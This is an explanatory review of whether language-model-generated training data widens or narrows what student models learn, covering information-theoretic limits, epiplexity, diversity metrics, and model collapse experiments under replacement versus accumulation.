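# Whether training data written by language models widens or narrows what new models learn

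## What it means to widen or narrow a training distribution

Synthetic data is text, code or worked solutions written by a language model and used to train another. All other training data is called organic, and most of it is text written by people. The model that writes the synthetic data is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. They can be unrelated systems or successive versions of one. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) treats synthetic data as a standard component of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and several recent models were trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) at that stage. Opinion is divided on whether the student learns things it would not have learned from organic text, or loses rare material and drifts toward the generator's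 habits.

### What a sample leaves out

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower its loss. The loss is the average of log 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If Q is the process that produced the text, expected loss is lowest when P equals Q. So a model with unlimited capacity and unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its source, meaning the relative frequency of everything in it.

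Training data is finite, so it misses some of the rare items that make up the tail of the distribution. A sample of n documents misses an item of probability p with probability (1 − p)^n, which is roughly e^(−np). If an uncommon surname or a bug peculiar to an old compiler turns up in one document in a million, a sample of a million documents has a 37 percent chance of missing it. One missing surname hardly matters, but a language has a great many items about that rare, and the sample misses more than a third of them. A generator trained on this sample may still produce some of the missing items by generalising, but nothing pushes it to produce them at the right rate. A sample of a million documents drawn from the generator will again miss rare items by chance.

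Developers usually cut the tail further, on purpose. The temperature setting T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, but a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99, 1 and 0.012 percent, so the rarest continuation goes from one time in a hundred to about one in 8,200. Top-p sampling, also common, keeps the most likely continuations until they cover some share of the probability, such as 95 percent, and discards the others. In this example it would discard the third. People use these settings because the unlikely continuations include typing errors and non sequiturs as well as rare surnames.

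People often confuse narrowing with model collapse. Narrowing is a loss of variety in the training data or in the student model's output, and a single generation is enough to cause it. Model collapse is progressive degradation over many generations, each trained on the output of earlier ones. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes the two, stating that synthetic text already converges on the most typical patterns at the first step and that iteration compounds the effect. Niklaus and colleagues, by contrast, invoke model collapse to explain why students do worse when trained on synthetic text alone, although their students train on one round of rewritten web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* also examines a single round and finds mixed evidence for "model collapse", although collapse in the sense used here takes many rounds. The experiments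 that made collapse famous repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models. A developer who rewrites a web crawl once does not start that process, but can still make rare kinds of text rarer.

"Narrow" can also describe either the data or the student model. Ten thousand algebra solutions in one layout are a narrow data set, but a student model that saw few worked solutions in its web text may still be able to do more after training on them.

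### Why developers want it anyway

Computing power grows faster than usable text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the effective stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, at around 300 trillion tokens, and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends held. The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the paper assumed that the web grew by 0 to 10 percent a year. Its estimate of the raw indexed web is very loose (510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion), but this matters less than one might expect because training sets grow so quickly. If the web grew by 20 percent a year instead of 10 for a decade, the extra text would cover about one more year of growth in training sets. Some kinds of text run short much sooner, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion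 Language Models* (2025) lists non-English languages, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine.

The easy remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) established that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for one to sixteen passes over their data and compared each run with runs on fresh text. A repeated token scores 1 if it is as useful as a new one and 0 if it adds nothing. On the second pass, tokens scored between 0.87 and 1.02. The average over all repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes when the training budget was small for the model's size, and after about ten at the largest budget.

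When the supply of text is fixed, extra computing power can make a model worse. With half a billion unique tokens, the loss in Chai and Xiong's fitted curves was lowest at 5.3 passes, and using more computing power, whether for a bigger model or for more passes, raised it. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but it is not clear that larger ones tolerate more repetition. In separate runs on a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. For a data-bound developer, meaning one who is short of fresh organic text relative to computing power, a rewritten page looks more useful than a sixth pass over the original.

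### The argument that it cannot help

There is a theorem that seems to forbid all this. Write X for whatever the model should capture about the world, D for its training data and Z for the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X. If training draws on nothing related to X except D, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

This is the data processing inequality. The information that D and Z together carry about X can be split in two ways, which gives I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z). The second term on the left is zero because Z came from D alone, and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

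Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model Z_t that writes a data set from which its successor Z_{t+1} learns. With no other input, I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) at every step. Random sampling adds no information about X, because the random numbers are independent of X. In practice, software samples with a pseudorandom number generator, so the synthetic data is a deterministic function of the old model, the prompt and a seed. Output computed from a model contains no more information about the world than the model's training data did.

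The inequality sets only an upper limit. Li and colleagues describe collapse as the predicted outcome of a closed loop, but the inequality alone would also allow a loop that never changes. The decline comes from small losses in each round, caused by finite samples and imperfect training. Li and colleagues give one example of the decline, from ongoing work and without figures. They trained a judge model to infer for itself what a user's request demanded and to decide whether responses complied, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed.

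### Four ways around it

The theorem is correct, so a recipe can avoid its conclusion only by violating at least one of its assumptions. Here are four ways to do that, and a recipe may use several at once.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the student had 200 million tokens of web text, which was rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a ready-made model trained on a much wider range of data. The student could therefore learn things that the generator had picked up from data the student never had. This transfer of a generator's knowledge or habits through its output is called distillation. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that their gains are not purely distillation, but they cannot rule out a contribution from it in this setting. Distillation moves information from one model to another without adding to the total, which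 is a problem for a developer whose generator trained on the same crawl that the student will get.

**Something outside the model checks the output.** A verifier, such as a test suite or a known answer, accepts some of the generator's attempts and rejects others. If S stands for its verdicts, Li and colleagues show that the ceiling rises to I(X;D) + I(X;S|D), where the second term is the information the verdicts add about X beyond the training data. Random sampling now helps, because it supplies the candidates the verifier chooses from. The verifier must stay fixed, because if it is retrained alongside the student, as in the example above, the loop is closed again and there is no outside check. *Escaping Collapse* addresses how much checking is enough, using a theory modelled on boosting, a technique that turns a very weak learning algorithm into an accurate classifier.

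**People add information through prompts and selection.** Niklaus and colleagues held the generator and the source pages fixed and changed only the written instruction. Student models trained on pages recast as mathematical word problems averaged 15.31 across a set of benchmarks, against 13.14 for pages recast in the style of Wikipedia. Replacing the one-billion-parameter generator with a 27-billion-parameter one lowered the word-problem score to 14.76. So changing a few sentences written by a person affected scores more than making the generator 27 times larger. Some of what those sentences add may be knowledge of what tests look like, and Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing good data with data that happens to share a benchmark's format.

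**A limited learner may get more from the same information in another form.** The inequality measures information for an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Those numbers contain exactly the same information about any task as the sentence does, yet they are much more useful to later models, and the inequality no longer holds when information is measured relative to a particular learner. Likewise, a student may miss a fact that its training text states once, awkwardly, but learn it from ten plain restatements. The restatements don't raise the ceiling I(X;D), but they can help because the student was far below it. The organic text is still worth keeping in the mix, since a student trained only on the rewrites gets only what the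 generator preserved.

### Epiplexity

The last of these ideas is easy to say and hard to pin down, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to give it a definition. Fix a computing budget T. Among all programs P that run within T and assign probabilities to the data X, choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

the length of the program plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to an observer with that budget. Noise has low epiplexity, because no program helps much and a trivial one does as well as any. A string like 010101 also has low epiplexity, because a very short program captures it. The measure is high when it takes a long program to compress the data, which is to say when there is a lot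 to learn.

Nobody can search over all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train a neural network and use its loss curve instead. For each token, they take the loss when it first appears in training and subtract the final network's loss on the same token, then add up the differences. The sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. They acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous. It is several times higher than a more rigorous but slower estimate, though the two rank data sets in much the same way.

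Their clearest example uses cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates step by step, each cell according to itself and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells and trained models to predict the last row from the first. The loss fell at once and then levelled off with rule 15, never fell with rule 30, and fell slowly and steadily with rule 54. Only rule 54 produced high epiplexity. The three programs are almost the same length and use the same amount of computation. So computation alone can produce data that a limited learner can learn from, but the same amount can also produce data with little or nothing to learn.

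A second experiment is closer to rewriting text. Finzi and colleagues trained two models on the same records of chess games, one with the moves followed by the final board and the other with the final board followed by the moves. The board-first order is harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the two models were equally good at chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was likely to win from a position.

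I think the line between computation and a verifier is blurry in the two theories rather than in the world. In Finzi and colleagues' account, AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman chess without any human games, is an example of information created by computation. By Li and colleagues' definition, the rules of the game would count as an outside environment. A rulebook or a proof checker is a short program, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing from watching it run, but a student with limited computing power gains the results of work it could not have done itself.

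In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether data with more epiplexity makes better models, which they considered a largely untested question. They trained a small model on each of five kinds of text separately and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks, which is encouraging but rests on five points. When they used epiplexity to choose the training mixture for a model of 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy reached 43.3 percent, against 42.8 for the best earlier method and 42.2 for no selection. They also rewarded a generator, without a verifier, for raising the epiplexity of a student model's data. That student did better on language tests than one trained on the same generator's unguided output. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) found a similar pattern among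 programs that write artificial training sequences, where higher epiplexity went with better prediction of organic text afterwards (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity; lower perplexity is better). Epiplexity separated broad families of programs well but ranked the programs within one search poorly.

The measure also doesn't depend on what the data is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can extract a lot of structure that doesn't help with the task at hand. A model that learns rule 54, for example, may learn nothing useful for other tasks. Still, learning unrelated structure sometimes helps. According to *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), earlier work by Bloem found that models trained only on the output of random computations predicted unseen real-world data better as they grew.

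### Measuring variety

Epiplexity does not measure whether a batch of synthetic text is narrower than the organic text it came from. Researchers have several more direct measures, but none is sufficient.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 means that a model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. An average hides the tail, so the spread of scores is a better measure of width. For example, a reference model might score a thousand crawled pages between 8 and 300, but score rewrites of those pages between 8 and 25. The rewriting would have removed the high-perplexity text, which included unusual writing as well as spam.

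A cruder check is to count distinct openings. Niklaus and colleagues told several small generators to write math problems and collected 10,000 outputs from each. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its outputs with the same word, "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings. They call Qwen 3's pattern template collapse. This narrowing happens within one generation, without recursive training.

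The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), estimates the effective number of different items in a sample. One fills a table K with the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, divides it by the number of items n, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n. For three documents of which two are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is about 1.89. Three identical documents would score 1, and three unrelated ones would score 3. The score depends on how one defines similarity, since two texts can share a layout but no content. It also needs no reference text, so gibberish can score high. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give more weight to rare items, for measuring the tail of the distribution.

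The remaining two measures evaluate the student. Loss on held-out organic text, which is human-written text that the student did not train on, shows whether synthetic data helped it model the original distribution. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, rewrites lowered that loss from 3.55 to 3.41. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that the student answers correctly, such as the reading-comprehension questions in SQuAD.

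Benchmark accuracy, the number developers quote most, can rise while variety falls. When Niklaus and colleagues had web pages rewritten as tables with a question and answer, the student's score on SQuAD rose by 18.72 points over a student trained on ordinary web text. The average score also rose, but the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 9.25 to 7.66. They attributed the loss to the reduced variety of language in the rewrites. Mixing organic pages back in recovered much of the ability that students trained only on synthetic text had lacked. Variety within the synthetic data also mattered, since generators that kept rigidly to one format tended to produce worse students. Even if every benchmark had improved, a social scientist who wants a model to reflect how differently people write would have reason to care about the narrowing.

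## Experiments that replace real text with model text

The experiment that gave model collapse its name appears in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* a year after the first preprint. Shumailov and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to later models once earlier ones had written most of the web. They used replacement, in which each generation of a model trains only on text that the previous generation wrote.

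### Nine generations of Wikipedia

The researchers began with OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model released by Meta, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered the model's perplexity on the collection from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the original articles. They trained the next model on this output, which was the same size as the original collection, and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

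The models generated their text with five-way beam search rather than random sampling. This method keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end, so even a perfect model of Wikipedia would overuse common phrases.

Shumailov and colleagues plot each generation's perplexity without listing the values, but they say it worsened by 20 to 28 points, which would put the later models at roughly 54 to 62 on real Wikipedia text. That is much worse than the 34 reached by fine-tuning on real text but well below the 115 measured before fine-tuning, so a model could learn some of the task from its predecessors' writing. At each step they carried forward the model that did best on real validation articles, so a developer without such articles might see a steeper decline.

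The decline was more striking in the text itself. Given a passage about who built English church towers in the fourteenth century, the model trained on real articles produced fluent but muddled text about architecture, including an eighteenth-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". The next generation's continuation mentioned St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

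Shumailov and colleagues scored each generation's output with the model trained on real articles. Over successive generations, this model assigned very high probability to a growing share of the text, but also very low probability to a growing share. The later models wrote less varied text and made more errors.

Language models often fall into loops like the one about jackrabbits, so repetition alone might have caused the decline. To test this, the researchers applied a repetition penalty of 2.0, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. The models avoided loops by choosing less probable continuations, and models trained on that text did even worse, with about double the original perplexity. The penalty is therefore not an easy fix, but repetition could still be a cause, since a penalty that strong also distorts ordinary sentences.

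### What finite samples do

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error: each generation trains on a finite sample, a model may be unable to represent the distribution it learns from, and training may not find the best version of the model. One can work out the effect of finite samples by hand for a model that only counts.

Suppose an item has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the first sample contains 1,000 items. The sample has a 37 percent chance of missing the item. The counting model sets each item's probability to its share of the sample, so a missed item gets a probability of zero and never returns. The item appears once with probability 0.37, twice with probability 0.18 and three or more times with probability 0.08, and the next generation starts from that count. An item that appeared once again has a 37 percent chance of being missed in the next sample. The chance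 that the item has been lost is 53 percent after two generations, 73 percent after five and 84 percent after ten.

After ten generations, the item survives in only 16 percent of such chains, but in those it is on average about six times as common as it was, so its average share across all chains stays at 1 in 1,000. If a chain runs long enough, only one item remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. An item's disappearance is less final in a neural network than in the counter, because a network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero.

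The spread of a numerical quantity also shrinks when each generation is fitted to the last one's output. Suppose sentence length follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and each generation draws 100 values from the last generation's distribution and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the values lie closer on average to that mean than to the true one, the expected fitted variance is 99/100 of the previous generation's. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the original.

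Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Yet the variance drifts to zero in almost every run. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. For example, a number that rises 20 percent and then falls 20 percent ends at 96 percent of its starting value. With samples of 100, the factor typically differs from 1 by about 14 percent. The median variance therefore shrinks by about 1 percent a generation, to 36 percent of its starting value after 100 generations and to less than a ten-thousandth after 1,000. The average stays constant only because the variance grows enormously in a few runs. After 1,000 generations, about one run in 80 still has more variance than it started with, and that fraction keeps falling. Maximum likelihood, which divides by 100, has both the drift and the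 bias, so after 100 generations its median variance is only about 13 percent of the starting value, although its average is 37 percent.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, describe the variance in the unbiased case as a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is its current one. A martingale that cannot go below zero must eventually settle at some value. Any positive variance would keep fluctuating, so the variance must settle at zero.

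They also calculated how long this takes, and the results are reassuring. An item that appeared λ times in the original data survives k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k), so a word that appeared 100 times has at least a 63 percent chance of lasting 100 generations. The formula is for single words, but it also matched their experiments on WikiText-2 with simple models that predict each word from the previous few. For a normal distribution, the time to collapse grows in proportion to the sample size. With a million values per generation, the median variance would take about 700,000 generations to halve. Finite samples explain why the rarest items disappear early, but hardly explain how a model's output went from church towers to jackrabbits in nine generations.

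### Sampling below temperature 1

How the models sample text is a more likely cause of narrowing, because its effect does not shrink as samples grow. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1.25. If the next model learns the result perfectly and samples in the same way, the power becomes 1.25², then 1.25³. After nine generations, a choice that human writers make 60 to 40 becomes 95 to 5, even with unlimited data.

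In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) trained a small network repeatedly on a body of text that included its own earlier output. Its loss on real text rose about 90 times faster when it sampled at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1. They also reran the Wikipedia protocol with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), sampling at 0.8, and after 15 generations its perplexity on real articles was about 1,960. The perplexity of OPT-125m, which is almost the same size and used the same articles, stayed near 60 over nine generations, so the severity of collapse depends on details of the set-up. They slowed GPT-2's decline but did not stop it, halving its perplexity to about 980, by also training each model on samples that it drew from itself at a temperature above 1, which gives unlikely words more weight.

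### Fewer words and fewer sentence structures

Perplexity on real text rises both when a model loses variety and when it picks up errors. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured variety directly over six generations of replacement. They began each generation with a fresh copy of OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family as OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it for three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers from the title and first sentence, and writing stories from short prompts.

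One measure of variety in wording is the percentage of three-word sequences in the output that are distinct. Variety in syntax is measured by turning each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and averaging the distances between trees. Variety in meaning is measured by averaging the distances between numerical representations of the sentences. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and human text is the reference point.

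| Task | Measure | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Wording | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries | Syntax | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| News summaries | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Paper abstracts | Wording | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Paper abstracts | Syntax | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Paper abstracts | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Wording | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
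| Stories | Syntax | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Guo, Shang and colleagues found that variety of wording fell in every task, while variety of meaning barely changed, although the sentences became less coherent. Syntactic variety fell by more than half for stories and by three quarters for summaries, but for abstracts it ended close to where it began.

Much of the loss came before any model had trained on model text. The wording score for stories fell by 32 points in total, and 26 of those were already lost at generation 1, whose models had trained only on human text. Guo, Shang and colleagues conclude that the decline is fastest for creative tasks. This holds for syntax, but after generation 1 the wording score fell by about 19 points for both summaries and abstracts and by fewer than 6 for stories. The settings for generating text also differed by task,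 from almost deterministic for summaries to fairly loose for stories, so it is hard to say how much of any difference comes from the task itself.

In the abstracts, a moderately common feature of the human text became repetitive over successive generations. Abstracts in the source collection often include a link to code or data. By the third generation, the sample output contained several such links in a row, as did the fifth generation's.

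A developer could easily miss all this. Guo, Shang and colleagues report each model's perplexity on its training data to check how well it fitted, and for stories this fell from 14.1 to 2.70 over the six generations. Model-written text is more predictable, so it is easier to fit, but perplexity on real text rises, as the Wikipedia experiment showed.

Variety fell faster in a variant of the story task that used a grammar classifier to discard the 20 percent of synthetic stories it rated least acceptable. A filter like this removes unusual sentences as well as broken ones.

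### Seven billion parameters and ten generations

Those two papers used models that were very small even for their time. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) ran ten generations with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion parameters each. The researchers started from 50,000 passages of ordinary text, and each generation wrote 50,000 continuations at a temperature of 0.8. Like Guo, Shang and colleagues, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model each time, so only the data passed from one generation to the next.

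The researchers wanted to know which parts of a language disappear first. They based their predictions on research on iterated learning, in which each person learns an artificial language from the previous learner's output. Languages become more regular as they pass along such a chain, and if nobody has to communicate with them, they end up too simple to express much.

Guo, Wu and Yiu tracked 50 grammatical constructions across generations of models, using entropy to measure their variety. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept only 32 percent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 for basic syntactic patterns like the simple transitive sentence. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43 percent, and the rare ones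 disappeared early. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular.

Their most distinctive finding concerns compositionality, which here means how closely similarity of meaning corresponds to similarity of grammatical form. On their scale it rose from 0.41 in the starting text to 0.47 at the third generation, then fell to 0.31 at the tenth. So a model's output can look better organised for a few generations before it decays. The early rise might have come only from removing noise, so they repeated the experiment with artificial starting text that was already perfectly regular. The score still rose, though only from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33.

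They also tried keeping only 70 percent of the passages. Choosing them at random made no real difference, and compositionality ended at 0.33. When they chose the passages that scored best on question answering, consistency and summarisation, it ended at 0.48, and the losses in vocabulary and verb forms were smaller. Filtering had sped up the decline in the story experiment, but the grammar classifier used there favoured sentences that looked normal, whereas these tests favoured passages from which a reader could recover information. The model that scored the passages, LLaMA-2-13B, was also larger and brought in knowledge from outside the loop.

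One of their measures is harder to accept. They fitted a curve to word frequencies and interpreted the fall in its exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as narrowing. On its own, a lower exponent means that the most common words are less dominant, so this interpretation depends on their other results.

Developers do not usually build a new model by fine-tuning it on a fixed set of passages. At the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues presented *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, which introduces collapsebench, a software framework that runs the whole loop of curating data, training and generating. Researchers had been using different set-ups and measures of collapse, so a shared framework makes their results easier to compare. The team used it to run the first test of collapse in continual pretraining, where a finished model keeps training on general text.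 When the share of synthetic data was high, accuracy fell consistently from round to round. Curating the synthetic data realistically reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models from the OLMo-2 family, which went through several rounds of continual pretraining on their own text. Simple recursive training improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks, whatever the model's size. The paper suggests that where self-training does work, the gains come from the knowledge that people build into the pipeline. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, warn that a model's factual accuracy can fall while its writing stays fluent.

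### A loss function that skips easy tokens

If collapse comes from models learning too well the phrases they already produce most often, one response is to stop them from learning those phrases. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reports on a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* that does this with a method called truncated cross-entropy. The method and main result match those of an earlier preprint, *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

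Truncated cross-entropy sets the loss to zero for any token to which the model gives a probability above a threshold, 0.9 in the main runs. Other tokens keep the usual loss, log 1/p, where p is the token's probability, so the model learns nothing from tokens it already predicts with confidence. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose this rule after noticing that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own output than to unseen human text. The skipped tokens should therefore come disproportionately from synthetic text, and the method does not require knowing in advance which documents a model wrote.

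The paper illustrates the idea with the shrinking normal distribution. Leaving out the values nearest the mean raises the variance of the rest. With 100 samples, dropping the most central 1 percent of values would raise the variance by about 1 percent, enough to cancel the expected loss. But the threshold has to be chosen carefully. In the paper's simulation, where an extra bias toward common values shrank the variance faster, a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse substantially, but with 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

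Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the truncated loss on versions of Llama and Gemma with about one billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added new human text, so the human share fell from 100 percent to about a sixth. According to the abstract, models trained with the truncated loss tolerated over 2.3 times more synthetic data before collapse. That figure is based only on the first portion of text, which the models had rewritten at every stage. The researchers tested whether the model assigned higher probability to true continuations of the original paragraphs than to false ones, and counted accuracy below 75 percent as failure, since guessing scores 50. The Llama model failed between the first and second generations with the usual loss, and after three with the truncated loss. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement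 as 1.7 times.

The results on broader benchmarks are less encouraging. For the Llama model on Wikipedia text, the average score on tests of grammar, common sense and retained facts fell from 65.9 to 59.4 percent with the usual loss and from 67.8 to 61.1 percent with the truncated loss. The model trained with the truncated loss scored higher at the start and at the end, but the decline was about six and a half points with both losses. On a mixed data set that included mathematics, the truncated loss reduced the decline only slightly, from 5.8 points to 5.1.

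### Conditions that real developers can avoid

The models in these experiments range from 125 million to a few billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies deploy. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily replicate their results with larger models trained from scratch, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. The OLMo-2 results suggest that size alone would not have helped. Still, nobody in these studies trained a series of large models from scratch, each on the previous one's output.

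There was also little or no selection of the model text. In the Wikipedia experiment, every block that a model wrote went into the next training set. Developers normally discard repetitive text, choose their prompts and sometimes check the output against known answers. In the experiments with filters, the grammar filter sped up the loss of variety, while the tests of usefulness slowed the loss of structure.

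Replacement is the least realistic condition, because a developer who already has a large crawl of human text has no reason to delete it when a new model arrives. In *Collapse or Thrive*, replacement led to collapse in every kind of task studied, but models trained on the real data together with all the synthetic data remained stable. Researchers quoted in King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) believe that even a single data point from the outside world may be enough to prevent collapse.

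## Experiments that keep the real text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, ran the recursive experiment in two ways. One series replaced the training data at each generation, as the Wikipedia experiment had. The other accumulated it, so each generation trained on the original text and everything earlier models had written.

### Stories, molecules and faces

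They trained their language models on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" text in this experiment is therefore synthetic, but it can stand in for human-written text because no model in the series wrote it. Very small models can learn to write coherent English from TinyStories, so the researchers could train a new model from scratch at every generation, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had only fine-tuned theirs. Each model trained for one pass over its data and then generated a new collection as large as the original.

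The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Models sampled at a temperature of 1 except where it says otherwise.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
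| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the real text with model output raised the loss in every series. The small GPT-2 model's perplexity rose from about 6 to about 18 in ten generations, and it reached roughly 19,000 at the lower sampling temperature. When model output accumulated alongside the real text, the loss in every series was lower at the fourth generation than at the first, even when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.3.

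That drop is weaker evidence for synthetic data than it looks, because by the fourth generation the accumulated collection is four times as large and the model takes four times as many training steps. In a run on a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 over four generations. A model trained on three passes over the same fifth, with no synthetic text, reached 1.99. Repeating the real stories helped more than adding three generations of synthetic ones, which fits Chai and Xiong's finding that the first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. When synthetic text replaced the real stories, the loss still rose to 2.18, even though the researchers let the training set grow as fast as the accumulated one.

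Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other kinds of generator. One predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, its loss stayed roughly constant with accumulation but rose with replacement, and nearly all of the rise came in the first generation trained on synthetic shapes.

The other generator produced pictures of faces. Under replacement, it ended up producing a single face. Under accumulation, the loss still rose, though much more slowly, and the pictures kept broad differences such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. The model could still accurately reconstruct a photograph of someone in glasses or a hat, so it had kept the ability to represent glasses even though it had mostly stopped generating them.

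### Why the error levels off

A simple example illustrates why accumulation works. A model estimates a single number w, such as an average, from T noisy observations. Its estimate is w + e₁, where e₁ is a random error with expected square E. The model then generates T new observations around this estimate, with the same amount of noise.

Under replacement, the second model is trained only on those observations, so its estimate is w + e₁ + e₂. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add. After n generations, the expected squared error is nE.

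Under accumulation, model n averages n batches of equal size. The average of the first n − 1 batches is the previous model's estimate, ŵₙ₋₁. The newest batch came from that same model, so its average is ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore

ŵₙ = [(n − 1)ŵₙ₋₁ + (ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

The error added in generation n is divided by n, so its square is divided by n². The total squared error after n generations is E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds (π²/6)E, or about 1.64E. After ten generations, the squared error is 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation.

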